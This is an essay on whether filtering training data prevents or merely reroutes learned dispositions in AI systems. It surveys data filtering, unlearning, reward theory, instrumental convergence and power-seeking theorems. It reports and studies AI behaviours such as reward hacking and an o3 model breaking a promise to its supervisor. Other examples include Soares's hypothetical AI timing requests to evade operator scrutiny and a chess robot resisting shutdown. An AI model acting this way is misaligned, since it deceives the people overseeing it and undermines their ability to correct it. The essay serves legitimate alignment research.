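# Does withholding experiences prevent a learned disposition or only reroute it?

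## What it means to withhold an experience from a learner

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn their behaviour from the data that developers train them on. Animals and children learn much of theirs from what happens to them. In both cases, an obvious way to keep a behaviour from developing is to leave out the experiences that would teach it. A developer can delete the rude replies from a set of example conversations, or a biologist can raise a songbird where it never hears another bird sing. The behaviour may then never appear, or it may appear later or develop from experiences that nobody thought to remove.

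Rosser and Lee ran the simplest version of this experiment in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They took a partly trained version of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish all its training data, and trained it further on about 25,000 examples of an assistant at work. The model picked up several habits, including telling distressed users that their feelings are valid. Rosser and Lee scored every example by how much it seemed to contribute to this habit, removed the top 10%, and retrained from the same starting point. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" near a word like "feelings" or "concern", so removing 10% seemed like plenty. But the retrained model used the phrase as much as before.

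Their method did work in an easier case. A model trained on a mixture of 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations gave broadly harmful answers 18.7% of the time. A second language model then chose 6,000 examples to remove, nearly all of them financial, and the rate fell to zero after retraining.

### How training changes a model

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same prediction task on a much smaller set of chosen demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), fine-tuning adds little ability and mostly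 shapes how a model uses the abilities it gained in pretraining.

Real training schedules have more steps. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, then a stage on long documents. After that, they fine-tune the model, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and apply reinforcement learning. They deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data. Removing examples from the fine-tuning set alone, as Rosser and Lee did, therefore withholds an experience from only one stage, and the model may already have had it in an earlier one.

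Each stage consists of a great many small updates. An update adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the example at hand becomes a little more probable. Other outputs shift as well, and Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, give a formula for the side effect. Let u be a token that the model trains on, in its context, and o some other token in some other context. One step on u changes the log-probability of o by approximately

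Δ(o, u) ≈ η · ⟨∇ log π(o), ∇ log π(u)⟩

Here π is the probability that the model assigns, η is the step size, and each ∇ is a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, negative when they point in opposing directions, and near zero when they are unrelated.

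How strongly a model comes to favour a behaviour depends roughly on the sum of these terms over training, and withholding a set of examples deletes their terms from the sum. Removing a few hundred examples should therefore eliminate the behaviour if they supplied nearly all of the sum, but not if a million innocent-looking examples each supplied a little. This is approximate because the gradients shift as the model changes, so removing early examples also alters the effect of later ones. Ren and colleagues document this kind of accumulation for conflicts, where many weak ones gradually wear away an existing behaviour. The formula also allows many weak agreements to build one up.

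### Dispositions, knowledge and evidence

A disposition is a stable tendency to act a certain way in certain situations. Philosophers also count fragility and solubility as dispositions. *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* describes these as "properties that may be possessed without being manifested". A glass on a shelf is fragile before anything strikes it. *Teleological Dispositions* discusses "masks", interference that stops a disposition from showing without removing it. Packing material masks the glass's fragility, and training a model to refuse may mask whatever the model would otherwise do.

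Knowing how to do something is different from being disposed to do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) separates what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Propensities are dispositions, while knowledge is what a model can state or do when prompted. A model can know exactly how a phishing email works and never write one unasked. This difference affects how far results about withholding knowledge apply to dispositions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had success in filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining, and noticed that other groups had much less success with toxicity. They suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a propensity needs no precise knowledge. If this conjecture holds, success in filtering out facts is weak evidence about whether filtering can keep a model from learning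 goals.

Propensities may also come in bundles. A persona is the character that a language model plays, and its traits tend to arrive together. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits they failed to remove belonged to an assistant persona that existed before fine-tuning, which fine-tuning merely called up. (They think the phrase about valid feelings is an exception, which fine-tuning did teach, and they could not filter it out all the same.)

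A filter can catch direct evidence, which is training data that shows the target itself. Indirect evidence is other data from which a learner can infer the target. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, studied the choice between "gave Y the X" and "gave the X to Y". English speakers prefer to put the shorter phrase first. Sentences of these two forms are the direct evidence for this preference, and the indirect evidence is the tendency throughout English to put short phrases before long ones. Small models trained on a corpus with no sentences of either form still came to prefer the shorter phrase first.

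Yao and colleagues' filter missed some of the sentences it was meant to remove from that corpus. A hand check of 4,000 sentences that had passed the filter found one it should have caught, which implied about 2,250 in the whole corpus, so they added about as many sentences with the order reversed to cancel them out. When the thing to be withheld is a concept rather than a sentence form, there may be no definite set of examples to remove. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and still have a model that draws something very like him.

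### Withholding and its neighbours

Withholding an experience means keeping the learner from updating on certain situations or data. The cleanest way is never to present them. A weaker way is to present them but block the learning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried both on medical text. In what they call removal, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it. In loss masking, they left the medical tokens visible as context and removed only the learning signal on them. They warn that masking might still let a model form useful representations of the medical words, since it reads them to predict the ordinary words that follow.

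Withholding takes different forms in reinforcement learning, because the model generates the experience itself. Suppose a programming task has a loophole that lets a model score well without doing the task. Exploiting it is called reward hacking. Developers can close the loophole so that the model never encounters it. They can also use screening, which leaves the loophole open but drops flagged attempts from the update, so the model has the experience but learns nothing from it directly. A penalty keeps the flagged attempts in the update and lowers their reward, which trains the model against the exploit rather than withholding the experience.

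The same contrast exists in fine-tuning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) takes one fixed selection of 1,600 examples and treats deleting them, giving them more weight and rewriting their answers as separate interventions. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* shows how much the choice of intervention can matter. For two unwanted traits of Gemini models, the researchers found small sets of prompts that could be dropped with almost no effect, while keeping the prompts and substituting another model's answers removed the trait. Substitute answers teach the model something new, whereas deletion leaves it to learn from the rest of the data.

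Finally, unlearning changes an already trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or behaviour. Bogen and colleagues stress that developers cannot find and delete an item in a model's parameters as they could in a database. Developers can retrain the model from scratch without the data, which is expensive, or settle for suppressing the output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that suppression and erasure depend on different parts of the network, so a model can stop expressing something that its internal representations still encode.

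### Four things that can happen

Suppose a developer withholds every example of flattery from a chat model. One possible outcome is prevention, in which the model does not flatter and teaching it to flatter later takes at least as much training as teaching a model that never had the habit.

Withholding can also merely delay learning. The model still learns to flatter from the usual kind of example, but later, perhaps because the filter missed a few or because a later stage of training contains some. Rathi and Radford's "compute slowdown" is a suitable measure of this delay. If a filtered model needs 100 times as much computation as an unfiltered one to reach a certain level on the unwanted material, the slowdown is 100. A large slowdown is useful, but the model can still learn the material with enough computation.

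Rerouting occurs when the learner acquires the disposition, or another behaviour that serves the same end, from experiences that were not withheld. The model might pick up flattery from sales letters. Or it might never compliment the user but agree with everything they say, which pleases people just as well.

The model might also develop a different disposition, with a different end, in place of the one prevented. It might become curt, for example. Some disposition will develop because a language model answers any prompt it gets, and where the training examples leave the answer open, it may fall back on patterns from pretraining. Replacement is not always easy to distinguish from rerouting, because the difference depends on what end a behaviour serves, which observers have to infer.

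### Telling the outcomes apart

A test right after training measures how often the behaviour appears on the test prompts. All four outcomes can produce a low figure, as can a mask, so telling the outcomes apart takes several comparisons. The figure is also often imprecise. With 100 prompts, a measured 2% fits true rates from about 0.2% to 7%. Even perfect precision would not help much. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate another that had never seen certain data. The two models' outputs came to match almost exactly, but the imitator still regained the missing ability far faster than the model it imitated.

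The most basic comparison is with a model trained on everything, which shows how strong the behaviour would have been if nothing had been withheld. Both models should train on the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, repeating a little of the remaining text for the filtered models to make up for what they had removed.

A control model with the same amount of data removed at random is also needed, because removing any examples can weaken a behaviour. In Rosser and Lee's financial mixture, removing 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate of harmful answers from 18.7% to 13.9%. Only a larger drop from removing selected examples is evidence that the selection mattered. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes the same control in work on grammar. For 15 constructions, removing the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched hurt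 accuracy more than removing an equal number at random.

Another kind of test puts the learner in situations unlike those removed. A filter for compliments will miss servile agreement, and so will a test that uses only the kind of prompt the filter removes.

The last comparison is later exposure, or the relearning test, in which researchers give the model the withheld examples and measure how much training it needs to bring the behaviour up to strength. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, describe how Hermann Ebbinghaus applied this idea to memory by measuring the share of the original learning time that he saved when he relearned something. A person may show savings even for material they cannot recall at all.

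The outcomes should then leave different traces:

| Outcome | Right after training | In unlike situations | On later exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Rare | Rare | As slow as in a model that never had it |
| Delay | Rare, but growing as training goes on | Rare at first | Somewhat faster, if learning has begun |
| Rerouting | Rare or common | The behaviour, or a substitute for it, appears | Usually fast |
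| Replacement | Rare | Some other behaviour appears | Hard to predict; the new habit may get in the way |

In a hypothetical example of the relearning test, a coding assistant falsely claims to have run tests in 40% of 500 trial tasks. One team patches the finished model by training it to stop. Another team deletes every false claim from the data and trains a filtered model from scratch. Both models now make the false claim in 2% of tasks, so these results don't distinguish them. Both teams then train their models on the same small set of false claims until the rate reaches 40%. The patched model takes 50 steps and the filtered model takes 5,000.

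To interpret these numbers, we need to know how many steps a model that certainly never had the habit would take to learn it. Suppose a control model, trained on text written to contain nothing of the kind, takes 5,200 steps. The savings are then 1 − 50/5,200, about 99%, for the patched model and 1 − 5,000/5,200, about 4%, for the filtered one. This means the patch hid the habit and, as far as this test can show, the filter prevented it.

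Both readings need a check. Relearning can be fast because the test itself teaches the model. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions about some invented authors, and its score rose on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. They recommend relearning tests that introduce as little new information as possible. Comparison with the control model also helps, since it gets the same lessons. Relearning can also be slow because the model is damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) separates models that resist relearning from models that have collapsed. If the filtered assistant were also a hundred times slower than its rival at learning an unrelated habit, its 5,000 steps would be very weak evidence of resistance to relearning.

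The test also doesn't show where a disposition came from. Suppose the filtered model had been the one that relearned in 50 steps, while the control model still needed 5,200. The filtered model had no old habit to suppress, so it must have learned nearly all of the disposition from the remaining data, perhaps from other kinds of unearned assurance. That would be rerouting, even though the model makes the false claim only 2% of the time.

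## The view that an experience never had leaves no disposition

The case for prevention is that a reward strengthens whatever led to it, so a reward that a learner never receives cannot strengthen anything. Alex Turner gives the best-known version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He says the idea grew out of many conversations with Quintin Pope, a fellow AI safety researcher.

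Turner argues against assuming that a system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward for its own sake. In the algorithms he has in mind, reward is a number that controls how training changes the system. His example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that came before it more likely in similar situations. These thoughts might include noticing that the pizza shop is nearby, or thinking that it would be fun to see friends. Hardly any of them are about reward, so the person mostly comes to like pizza and company.

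Pope and Turner built a broader theory of human values on this idea. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, summarized it in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). The summary describes values as "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. Each shard forms through rewarding events. For instance, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke.

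If this view is right, people's values depend on which rewards they have actually had. Humans are born with a reward response to sugar and fat, but someone who has never eaten ice cream has had no reward that could create a taste for ice cream in particular. The view also implies that AI developers should never reward behaviour they don't want, which may be hard because they often don't know exactly what their scoring rules reward.

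Turner's most vivid example is an addictive drug. According to textbook proofs, certain reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes each value back to the situations that lead there. Suppose an enormously rewarding drug exists on the other side of the world. After enough rounds, its value reaches a person's home, and the best policy is for that person to pack a suitcase and travel to the drug.

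But these proofs assume that the algorithm covers every situation, and real people don't. Turner points out that a learner that tried every action would soon kill itself. A person who never takes the drug never learns to crave it, even if a few doses would cause addiction, so withholding the drug would fully prevent the craving.

### An untried action, worked through

The same point holds exactly in the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, which makes each action the learner samples more likely in proportion to the reward it brings. Suppose each action i has its own adjustable score θᵢ, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

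π(i) = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

After the learner takes action a and receives reward r, the algorithm adds η · r · ∇ log π(a) to the scores, where η is the learning rate. Since log π(a) = θₐ − log Σⱼ exp(θⱼ), its derivative with respect to θᵢ is 1 − π(i) for the action taken and −π(i) for every other action. The update is therefore

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η · r · (1[i = a] − π(i))

where 1[i = a] equals 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest.

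Suppose a learner chooses among three actions, A, B and C, whose scores all start at zero, so each has a probability of one third. The learner takes A and receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, A's score rises by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the scores of B and C each fall by 1/3. The exponentials of the new scores are about 1.95, 0.72 and 0.72, which gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If A then becomes unavailable, B and C still have equal scores, so the learner picks each half the time.

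This calculation illustrates the argument from untried rewards. The reward that C would have given could have been 1 or 1,000 without changing the result, because r is only the reward that the learner collected.

However, the argument shows only that a reward the learner never receives changes nothing. The learner may already be inclined toward C. Here C starts at one third, and a learner that started out preferring C to B would still prefer it after the update. For a language model, the starting probabilities come from earlier stages of training, and keeping a behaviour out of reinforcement learning leaves them in place.

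Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting point matters. They tried to teach several small Qwen models a particular line from a film through reinforcement learning, rewarding only the complete line. Qwen3-8B never produced the line in 10,000 samples before training, and it never did afterwards. When they first fine-tuned a copy of the same model to give the line 42.8% of the time, reinforcement learning raised the rate to 100%. Results were mixed for models that already produced the line occasionally before training. One went from 3.5% to 99.9%, another from 0.48% to 10%, and a third from 0.31% to 0.71%.

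The theory predicts this, but the result depends on all-or-nothing rewards. When Clay and colleagues instead gave partial credit for text that came close to the line, the model that had reached 10% reached nearly 50%. The difference was larger on a competition mathematics problem, where a model that initially succeeded 3.9% of the time reached 10.2% when only the right answer counted and 92.2% when it also got credit for intermediate steps.

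Both models could already solve the problem occasionally, so partial credit made a rare behaviour common rather than creating a new one. Another copy, which the researchers had first trained to avoid the right answer, never solved the problem under either reward, although partial credit did teach it many of the steps. The experiment still matters for withholding experiences, because partial credit rewards things the learner does try, and each success makes the next step more likely. A developer who never rewards outright fabrication in training but does reward small exaggerations may still let the model learn most of the steps towards fabrication.

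### When actions share a weight

In the worked example, each action had its own score, but in a neural network the same parameters help produce many outputs. This is the main objection to the argument for prevention, and a small change to the example shows it.

Let A be an honest compliment, B frank criticism and C flattery. Each reply keeps its own weight, but A and C also share a weight s, which we can think of as a tendency to say pleasant things. The scores are now

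z(A) = a + s,  z(B) = b,  z(C) = c + s

All the weights start at zero, so each reply again has a probability of one third. The learner gives an honest compliment and receives a reward of 1. As before, a rises by 2/3, while b and c each fall by 1/3. The shared weight rises by 1 minus the combined probability of the two replies that use it, or 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The new scores are 1 for A, −1/3 for B and 0 for C.

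Now a user submits work that deserves no compliment, so only B and C are available. C's score is 1/3 higher than B's, so the learner picks C with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1/3)), or about 58%. It has become more inclined to flatter than to criticize, without ever having flattered anyone.

| | A | B | C | C when only B and C are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
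| After, with separate weights | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 50% |
| After, with A and C sharing a weight | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 58% |

With all three replies available, C's probability has fallen from 0.33 to 0.23. A developer who tested the learner only where honest compliments were possible would conclude that training had made flattery rarer. The new preference for C over B shows only when A is unavailable. Further rewards for A would strengthen that preference, raising C's share against B toward a limit of two thirds.

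Sharing weights can also help the developer. If the shared weight counted for A but against C, the same single reward would cut C's share against B to about 27%. Withholding a behaviour fully prevents training from affecting it only when it shares no weights with the behaviours the learner tried. Otherwise, the effect depends on which behaviours those were and how the network represents them and the untried one. Withholding C also means that training can't discourage it directly.

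*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports what looks like the same effect in real models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for incorrect answers in narrow subject areas. The models then behaved badly in many other areas, which is known as emergent misalignment. The reward did not describe bad behaviour in general, but the researchers suggest that training may have drawn on a representation of it that the models already had. The effect was stronger in models without safety training, which fits the earlier point that starting tendencies matter.

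Turner and Pope's theory allows for this. They never claimed that a reward strengthens only the exact act before it. Turner gives the example of someone who already runs from wolves, is frightened by a bear, and learns to run from large furry animals in general. Reward can also strengthen the reasoning behind an act, which is why training only on honest solutions can still make a model cheat more if the reasoning in them dwells on cheating. The theory therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the drug example suggests. Withholding an experience prevents learning from that experience, but related experiences can still teach some of the same things.

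### Rewards that a learner can foresee

Another objection is that an intelligent learner can know about a reward without experiencing it. People who have never tried heroin know that it feels good. A capable AI system could likewise work out that tampering with its scoring program would give it a perfect score, and tamper with the program the first time it had the chance.

Turner replies that foreseeing a reward is different from wanting it. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. The robot may come to understand that the button strengthens whatever it has just done. But the rewards have strengthened its tendencies to notice trash and put it away, and it judges the idea of pressing the button by those tendencies. If it pressed the button itself, it would probably come to care more about the button and less about trash. Because it cares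 about trash now, that is a reason not to press it. Similarly, many people avoid heroin because they know what it would do to them.

This reply is persuasive if the learner acts on its existing values, but some algorithms don't work that way. A learner that predicts the reward of each available plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction would choose C as soon as it predicted a large reward there, even if it had never tried C. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In a 2023 note, Turner limited his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, including REINFORCE and PPO, which is widely used on language models.

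Foresight can also lead a learner to try a reward for the first time. A person may take a drug out of curiosity or to please friends, without any craving for it, and the reward then reinforces taking it. The reply from people who hold this view covers such cases only if something keeps the learner away from the reward. Turner advises keeping the button out of the AI's reach until it can understand the effects of pressing it.

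In 2025, Turner acknowledged that language models raise a further difficulty for his argument that a learner early in training would have no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about rewards and AI systems before reinforcement learning begins. It may already produce thoughts about what will score well, and training can strengthen those thoughts like any others.

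Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found evidence that this happens. They studied saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned each copy on invented documents about what its grader, the program that scores its answers, rewarded. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and another set reversed the two. The documents didn't show AI systems acting on these preferences, so the models had no such behavior to imitate.

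The researchers then gave the models a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it. A copy from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy had usually broken its promise even before reading the documents, so the ones about honesty changed its behavior more. The grader's supposed preferences also increasingly influenced trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though this trend was weak on some tasks.

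So a model can act on a reward it has only read about. This doesn't refute Turner's claim that wanting a reward has to come from somewhere, because the late copy had had much more reinforcement learning than the early one. That training had probably strengthened a general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing it. The habit acts like the shared weight in the worked example, connecting rewards the model has received to rewards it has never received. Once a model has this habit, withholding one reward may have little effect, since learning that the reward exists could be enough to change what the model does.

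## The view that the disposition arrives by another route

The case for rerouting starts with learners that pursue a goal. If a behaviour was only a means to that goal, removing the behaviour leaves the goal in place, and the learner has as much reason as before to find another means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the result the "nearest unblocked strategy".

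Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to found, explains the idea through a story about an AI system whose goal is human happiness. At first the system tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When its programmers make it more capable, it plans to give people heroin. They add a large penalty for that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the official list, so it tries to invent one that isn't listed. After further penalties, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign for heroin. The programmers penalize the campaign too, and the system goes back to helping with the garbage. The problem seems solved until the system is capable enough to resist further editing and notices that it could alter people's brains directly.

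The programmers in this story use penalties, but withholding experiences has the same weakness. If they had deleted every mention of heroin from the training data, the system would still have searched for ways to make people happy, and cocaine would still have been one of them.

The argument applies only if the system chooses actions by some criterion, such as their consequences, so that when one action is blocked, its search can find a similar one that meets the same criterion. There also have to be too many possible actions for anyone to list all the bad ones. In tic-tac-toe, a rule against playing in the centre works because we can check the other eight squares and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre. Nobody can do the same for every chemical that makes people feel good. Yudkowsky therefore recommends giving an AI system a list of approved strategies rather than forbidden ones.

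One commenter on the Arbital entry accepted the logic but doubted it would matter much, since sensible developers wouldn't build a system to maximize something and then patch the bad results. Yudkowsky suspected their real disagreement was about whether advanced AI systems will pick the highest-scoring option from a very large set. If they do, he expects the problem to come back whatever the developers intended.

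### Three routes to one goal

How much blocking one route helps depends on the drawbacks of the others. Suppose a learner values a goal at 8 and can reach it by three routes, whose drawbacks total 4, 6 and 9. The drawbacks include everything that counts against a route from the learner's point of view, such as effort, risk and damage to other things it values. The learner takes the first route, for a net gain of 4.

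If a developer closes the first route, the learner takes the second and gains 2. It is worse off but still reaches the goal. If the developer closes the second route as well, the learner would lose 9 by taking the third to reach a goal worth 8. It does better to give up, so the behaviour stops even though the third route is still open.

| Routes open | Best remaining route | Net gain from taking it | Result |
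|---|---|---|---|
| All three | First, costing 4 | 4 | Goal pursued by the first route |
| Second and third | Second, costing 6 | 2 | Goal pursued by the second route |
| Third only | Third, costing 9 | −1 | Goal abandoned |

In general, if the goal is worth V, the learner keeps pursuing it as long as it can find an open route whose drawbacks total less than V. Withholding prevents the behaviour only if it blocks every such route. Withholding is less hopeless than the happiness story suggests, because developers can ignore routes whose drawbacks are too large.

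However, the routes worth taking can change. If the learner becomes more capable and the effort required for the third route falls from 9 to 7, the behaviour returns, with a net gain of 1. It also returns if the goal becomes worth 10. In both cases, the developer's filter works as well as it did before.

The example also assumes that a developer can close a route. Withholding experiences only leaves the learner unpracticed in that route or unaware of it, and the learner may still work it out from other information.

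### Deception built from harmless skills

Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) describes how this might happen. Soares, an AI safety researcher, was responding to colleagues who thought that developers could simply train an AI not to deceive people. He imagines an AI that designs biology experiments and sends the instructions to a laboratory run by humans. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that internal mechanisms shut down any deceptive thought as it begins.

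The human operators inspect unusually long instructions and often interrupt and discard them. The developers leave these interrupted runs out of training so that the AI won't learn to treat interruption as failure. But the AI still has records of the runs that went ahead, in which longer instructions brought longer delays. Because it has never seen a rejected request, it extrapolates from these delays and estimates a more than 1% chance that its next request will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

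The AI treats this as an ordinary engineering problem. It looks for patterns in the delays and finds that they are related to the operators, but its anti-deception mechanisms then stop that line of thought. Another part of the AI notices that the work has stalled and tries to solve the problem in an abstract form, which has helped before. It represents the operators as points in a network, with numbers for how carefully each one checks. It then searches the network and finds that it should wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first. The AI has found a way to avoid scrutiny, and its anti-deception mechanisms didn't react because they had never had to work on networks.

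The developers in this story both penalized deception and withheld the interrupted runs, and the AI got around both with skills they wanted it to have. Soares argues that this makes the problem hard. Developers can train an AI to avoid openly deceptive thoughts without making it much less capable, but training it not to look at problems from new angles would cripple it. Whether deceiving the operators would help the AI is a fact about its situation, and a good general problem solver tends to discover such facts. The skills can also develop gradually on harmless problems and then combine all at once, so there may be no early, clumsy deception for developers to catch.

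Soares calls his story fanciful, and he has no experiment to support it. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who read a draft, wondered why the AI wouldn't find something far more mundane than a network search. Soares thought this a fair question, though a simpler way around the training would still worry a developer. The story is weaker in assuming that training against deception affects only particular thoughts and leaves the AI's aims fixed. If that training also made the AI care about being honest with its operators, the abstract solution would no longer appeal to the AI once it understood what the solution meant.

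Soares sees two possible solutions. One is to build an AI that wouldn't actually benefit from deception, so that it could consider the question freely and decide against it. In the three-route example, this means leaving no route worth taking. The other is to keep the AI from ever combining its skills in a way that reveals the benefits of deception. He thinks this would require understanding the AI's workings much more deeply than his colleagues expected to need.

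### Behaviours that serve almost any goal

Yudkowsky's system had one particular goal, but the case for rerouting is stronger if some behaviours are so widely useful that almost any goal could lead to them. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

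Omohundro's example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot that only wants to play chess. It will resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess, although nobody taught it to value its own survival. Omohundro also considered trying to stop a system from modifying itself. He said that if self-modification would serve the system's goals, it will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Even a built-in revulsion to changing its own code might only lead it to build another agent to do the work.

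In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The goals he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

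If the thesis is true, deleting every example of self-preservation from the training data would do little to prevent it, because the system's other goals would still give it a reason to preserve itself. Bostrom adds that we can predict an agent's intermediate goals but not the specific actions it will take to reach them. A developer might therefore know that a system will seek resources but not know which situations to withhold.

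Bostrom allows that these goals are sometimes not worth pursuing. An agent may reasonably decline to develop a technology that takes more to develop than it would return, and an agent without easy ways to gather resources may not gather more. The learner whose only remaining route costs 9 is in this situation.

### The power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner, whose essay on reward underlies the case for prevention, had earlier helped to put instrumental convergence into mathematical form. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. They define the power of a state s as

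POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V*(s) is the most reward that an agent starting from s can collect under R, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step.

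Power here means the ability to achieve a range of goals, and it grows with the number of useful options. Suppose the reward in each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end must accept the reward there, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state can choose the better of two rewards, so its state's power is 2/3.

The theorems then count how many reward functions favour keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give an example from the video game Pac-Man. In one direction a ghost will kill the player, and in the other the player can reach a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two and a fruit gets it in four, so twice as many assignments favour staying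 alive as favour dying. Turner and colleagues prove that similar counts hold wherever one choice offers a copy of everything the other offers. Being shut down usually leads to a single state with no way out, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

The proofs assume that the world is finite, that the agent can observe it completely, and that the agent acts optimally. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. And "most" refers to a count that weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may still be hard to choose rewards that don't encourage agents to seek power in harmful ways.

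Turner and Tadepalli showed that the agent's decisions only need to be "retargetable", not optimal. This means roughly that whenever the agent would choose death, swapping some of its settings, such as the rewards for two outcomes, would make it choose survival instead. One of their counterexamples is a "stubborn" agent that takes the same action whatever its settings.

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to explore a temple full of traps. An early reinforcement learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no reward beyond it could affect what the algorithm learned. Developers can rely on this only while the learner explores badly. A better explorer would find the other rooms, and rewards there could then shape its behaviour.

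These theorems are about what would be useful for most goals, and don't establish whether a trained system will have such goals and act on them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that it is much harder than defenders of instrumental convergence assume to show that a system will pursue something because it is useful. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In the three-route example, such values count against a route. A developer who could instil them would block many routes at once, including some nobody had thought of.

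Turner himself became a critic, writing in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He blamed the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that maximize reward. The mathematics is still correct, but it supports the rerouting view only for a system that chooses its actions to achieve goals.

### Habits and ends

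Many learned behaviours may not serve a goal. A chatbot might end every answer with an offer of further help simply because the answers in its training data did. Like the stubborn agent, it doesn't choose the behaviour for its results, so deleting those offers from the data would not lead it to look for a substitute.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has learned a goal or a habit. Thorstad mentions an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. It may have had the goal of owning keys or just a habit of picking them up. Researchers could test this by putting a wall between the agent and the nearest key. An agent with only the habit might keep walking into the wall, while one with the goal would look for a way around. Experiments in which a model replaces one blocked reward hack with another are the same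 kind of test. Biologists ask a similar question about animals that reach the same stage of development by different paths.

A learner can also reach a disposition by another route without having any goal of its own, if the process that shapes it keeps rewarding the result. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* gives an example from simulated evolution. A researcher deleted mutants that replicated too fast in a test environment, and the organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test and resume afterwards.

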